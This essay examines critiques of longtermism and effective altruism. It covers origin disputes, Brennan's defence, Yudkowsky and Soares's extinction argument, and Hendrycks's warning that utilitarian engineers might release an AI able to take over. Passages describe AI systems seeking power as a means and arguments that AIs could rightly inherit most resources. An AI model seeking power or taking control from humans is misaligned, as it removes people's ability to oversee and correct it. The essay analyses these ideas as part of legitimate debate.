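The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk from April, says that longtermism "comes before not after" effective altruism. In the standard story, Ord and MacAskill took up Peter Singer's argument about our duties to the distant poor and later extended it to distant generations. She points instead to Bostrom, who joined the Extropians' list as a graduate student and recast transhumanist ideas for philosophers. By 2006 Ord was working with him, and by 2009 Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs. MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" only in 2017. Crary adds that Ord and MacAskill never mention transhumanism in their books on the subject.

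The dates support her. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" six years before Giving What We Can was founded, and in 2006 he and Ord wrote a paper arguing that people resist enhancing human abilities partly because of a bias towards the status quo. Effective altruists did not have to invent longtermism, because Ord already knew Bostrom, who had made the case for it.

Crary is less convincing when she says that longtermism originated in Silicon Valley. Longtermism combines a forecast about machines with a moral claim about the value of people who don't yet exist. The forecast and the transhumanist hopes circulated among the Extropians, but the moral claim comes from Sidgwick, Sagan and Parfit. Bostrom, who brought the two parts together, seems to have become interested in extinction through Leslie's doomsday argument.

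Crary and Torres also overstate how much Bostrom's definition of existential risk owed to transhumanism. Crary says that Bostrom coined the term for threats to humanity's chance of becoming posthuman. That describes only a crunch, one of his four classes of existential risk. Another class, a bang, is the end of intelligent life from Earth. Torres told Gebru that Bostrom defined the term in transhumanist terms and widened it a year later to include utilitarian ones. Bostrom used the same wording in his 2002 and 2003 papers, and in 2003 he added a calculation of how many lives were at stake. Torres is right, though, that the 2002 paper already treated a future without posthumans as a disaster.

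Crary's main charge is that longtermism gives AI companies a moral excuse for the harm they do now, such as exploiting workers and using huge amounts of energy. In 2022 Musk called "Astronomical Waste" "likely the most important paper ever written". His praise shows that he liked the argument, but he had co-founded OpenAI seven years earlier and may have wanted to build AI whatever philosophers said. Letters between the founders of AI companies from before 2015 would be better evidence of whether the philosophy influenced them, because they could show whether the founders considered future generations or only profit and rivals when deciding what to build.

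### What origins can and cannot prove

Even if the critics are right about every date and friendship, AI might still kill everyone. People can come to a true belief for bad reasons, and a forecaster's hopes don't affect whether the forecast is true.

Some critics also argue about the machines themselves. Crary doubts that language models could start improving themselves explosively, because she thinks that would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better machine, which it could do without reflecting on its impulses. Grba says there is no reason to expect a program with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Most people who fear such programs agree, but they expect a program to seek power as a means, because power is useful for nearly any goal.

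Origins do matter when we rely on other people's judgement. If forty of fifty researchers are worried, that is strong evidence if they studied the question separately, but little more evidence than a single website if the forty all learned to worry there. Gebru and Torres's map of friendships and funding helps here by showing whose opinions are not independent. For the same reason, Karnofsky's change of mind depended heavily on talking to AI researchers outside the movement.

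### Ozy Brennan's reply

The best-known defence is *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), by the writer Ozy Brennan. Brennan thinks the acronym helps explain the assumptions behind certain conversations. Republicans and Democrats disagree about most things, but a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to infer what everyone in a conversation believes from the assumptions behind it. Effective altruists often accept the arguments about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

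Brennan's best evidence is how inconsistent these people are. Some of them speak of a "crazy train", a series of arguments that leads to stranger and stranger conclusions, and most stop accepting the arguments at some point. One person works to prevent engineered pandemics and gives a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Another worries about AI but rejects the idea that a larger and less happy population could be better than a smaller and happier one. Brennan says nobody can explain very well why they stopped where they did. This casts doubt on the movement's claim to follow reason, but it is also hard to reconcile with the idea that its members share a single ideology. Brennan describes types of people without counting them, so a survey that asked about each belief separately would be a better test. The results would support Gebru and Torres if the people who feared AI nearly always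 held the other beliefs too.

Brennan also says that the real disagreement is about facts. Torres fears that longtermists will neglect climate change. But Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand, and someone who cares about all future generations should find that figure more alarming than someone who doesn't. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely than climate change to kill everyone, and to do so soon. Brennan concludes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", since anyone who expects AI to drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about it.

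This is true of whether to worry, but not of how much to give up. Alexander imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living would value each option at a hundred million lives. Someone who also counts ten trillion future people would value preventing the war about a thousand times more, even though the two agree on every fact. Alexander thought such choices were rare in practice, and for grants he may be right. But they come up whenever somebody asks how long to delay a superintelligence, where the same figures can justify waiting weeks or more than a century.

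### The case without future lives

Alexander argued in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (April 2022) that people rarely need to take the long view to care about existential risk. He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052, so a reader under about fifty could expect to be alive for it. Asking that reader to care about the year 30,000 first only gives them another premise to reject.

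His post is about how to persuade people, so it is weak evidence about why he or anyone else was worried. He wrote that philosophers who are motivated by the long term should say so, and recommended the simpler argument for everyone else. MacAskill replied that he would rather promote longtermism, because it is closer to what he fundamentally believes. He feared that people who took up the cause for their own sake might learn how good AI could be for them, decide that the risk was small by comparison, and push for speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper later showed how tempting that reasoning could be.

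MacAskill's reply also shows how hard it is to tell strategy from a change of mind. He had once defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority, but by 2022 he was promoting the weaker claim that it should be *a* key priority. He said that he was more confident of the weaker claim, and that it would get almost all the value of the stronger one because the two usually recommend the same actions. A critic could cite the second reason as evidence of strategy, while a defender could cite the first as evidence that his view had changed.

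In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train modern AI systems without designing their goals, that a superhuman system would therefore pursue goals nobody intended, and that it would kill us in the process. They want governments to halt the work worldwide. The argument requires readers to accept a forecast and want to go on living, but not to care about people not yet born.

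That is very different from Soares's tragedy "on an astronomical scale". But the two positions are consistent, since a person can think that building such a machine today would kill everyone and that never building one would be a terrible waste. The book gives the reason most readers already share, but this doesn't show that its authors have dropped the other reason.

Yudkowsky has given an unusually direct clue to his priorities. Truthdig quotes his answer when he was asked how many people he would allow to die to prevent the machine from being built. He wanted enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", because then there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres takes this as proof that future people matter more to Yudkowsky than present ones.

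A rough calculation supports part of that reading. If AI has a 95 per cent chance of killing all eight billion of us, and a war would certainly prevent it, then an average of 400 million people would survive if AI were left alone. Someone who counts only the living should therefore refuse any war that leaves fewer survivors than that. A viable population could be thousands of times smaller. So unless Yudkowsky was almost perfectly certain of doom, he must also have been giving weight to humanity's continued existence. But he need not have been adding up trillions of future lives, because someone who is simply attached to humanity would accept the same minimum number of survivors.

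### Utilitarians inside the AI companies

Most critics accuse utilitarians of exaggerating the danger of AI, but *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, accuses them of being part of that danger. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote it, is himself worried about extinction and directs the Center for AI Safety, which Gleiberman lists among the organisations funded with effective altruist money.

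Hendrycks begins with the total utilitarian's rule that every mind's wellbeing counts equally, whatever its species. If AIs can feel, and can turn a unit of electricity into more happiness than a person can, then total happiness is greatest when AIs get nearly everything. Philosophers used to call such a being a "utility monster" and treated it as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom have renamed it a "super-beneficiary", and they discuss a compromise that gives such beings 99.99 per cent of resources and people the rest. Barnett had used the same premises to argue that utilitarians have little reason to fear an AI takeover. Hendrycks concludes that people who hold these premises should not be in charge of AI.

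He worries about what might happen if voters decided to keep people in control for good. Some engineers might believe that this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness, and release a machine that could take over despite some risk of extinction. He doesn't claim that anybody at an AI company wants humanity to die out.

His evidence that there are many such people is weak. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because AIs would be morally superior to us, and about 5 per cent because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses, and somebody who thinks machines would be morally better than people need not be a utilitarian. Hendrycks's other evidence is personal ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, once shared a house with Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic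 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Like Gebru and Torres, Hendrycks infers people's motives from the groups they belong to, and Karnofsky is a poor example because he never fully accepted the argument from future lives.

Effective altruists raised other objections in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay. One wrote that the movement was almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, as slave owners might have done. Another pointed out that a machine with badly chosen goals would not fill the universe with happiness of any kind, so even a utilitarian who wanted AIs to inherit it would first have to solve the safety problem.

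Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. According to one commenter, the theory gives the family dog about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Eigenism also doesn't remove the temptation to gamble on AI. A utilitarian who expects happy AIs to produce ten times as much wellbeing as people would should accept up to a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Bostrom's simplest 2026 calculation implies that someone who cares only about people now alive should accept a chance of up to about 97 per cent. The same reasoning would apply to a devoted parent who shared Bostrom's hopes for longer lives.

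So a person's moral theory alone does not show whether they would take the risk. A confidential survey of AI company staff could ask what chance of extinction they would accept, and in return for what. The rules that companies write for their models would also be evidence, particularly any rules for cases where human control conflicts with greater total wellbeing.
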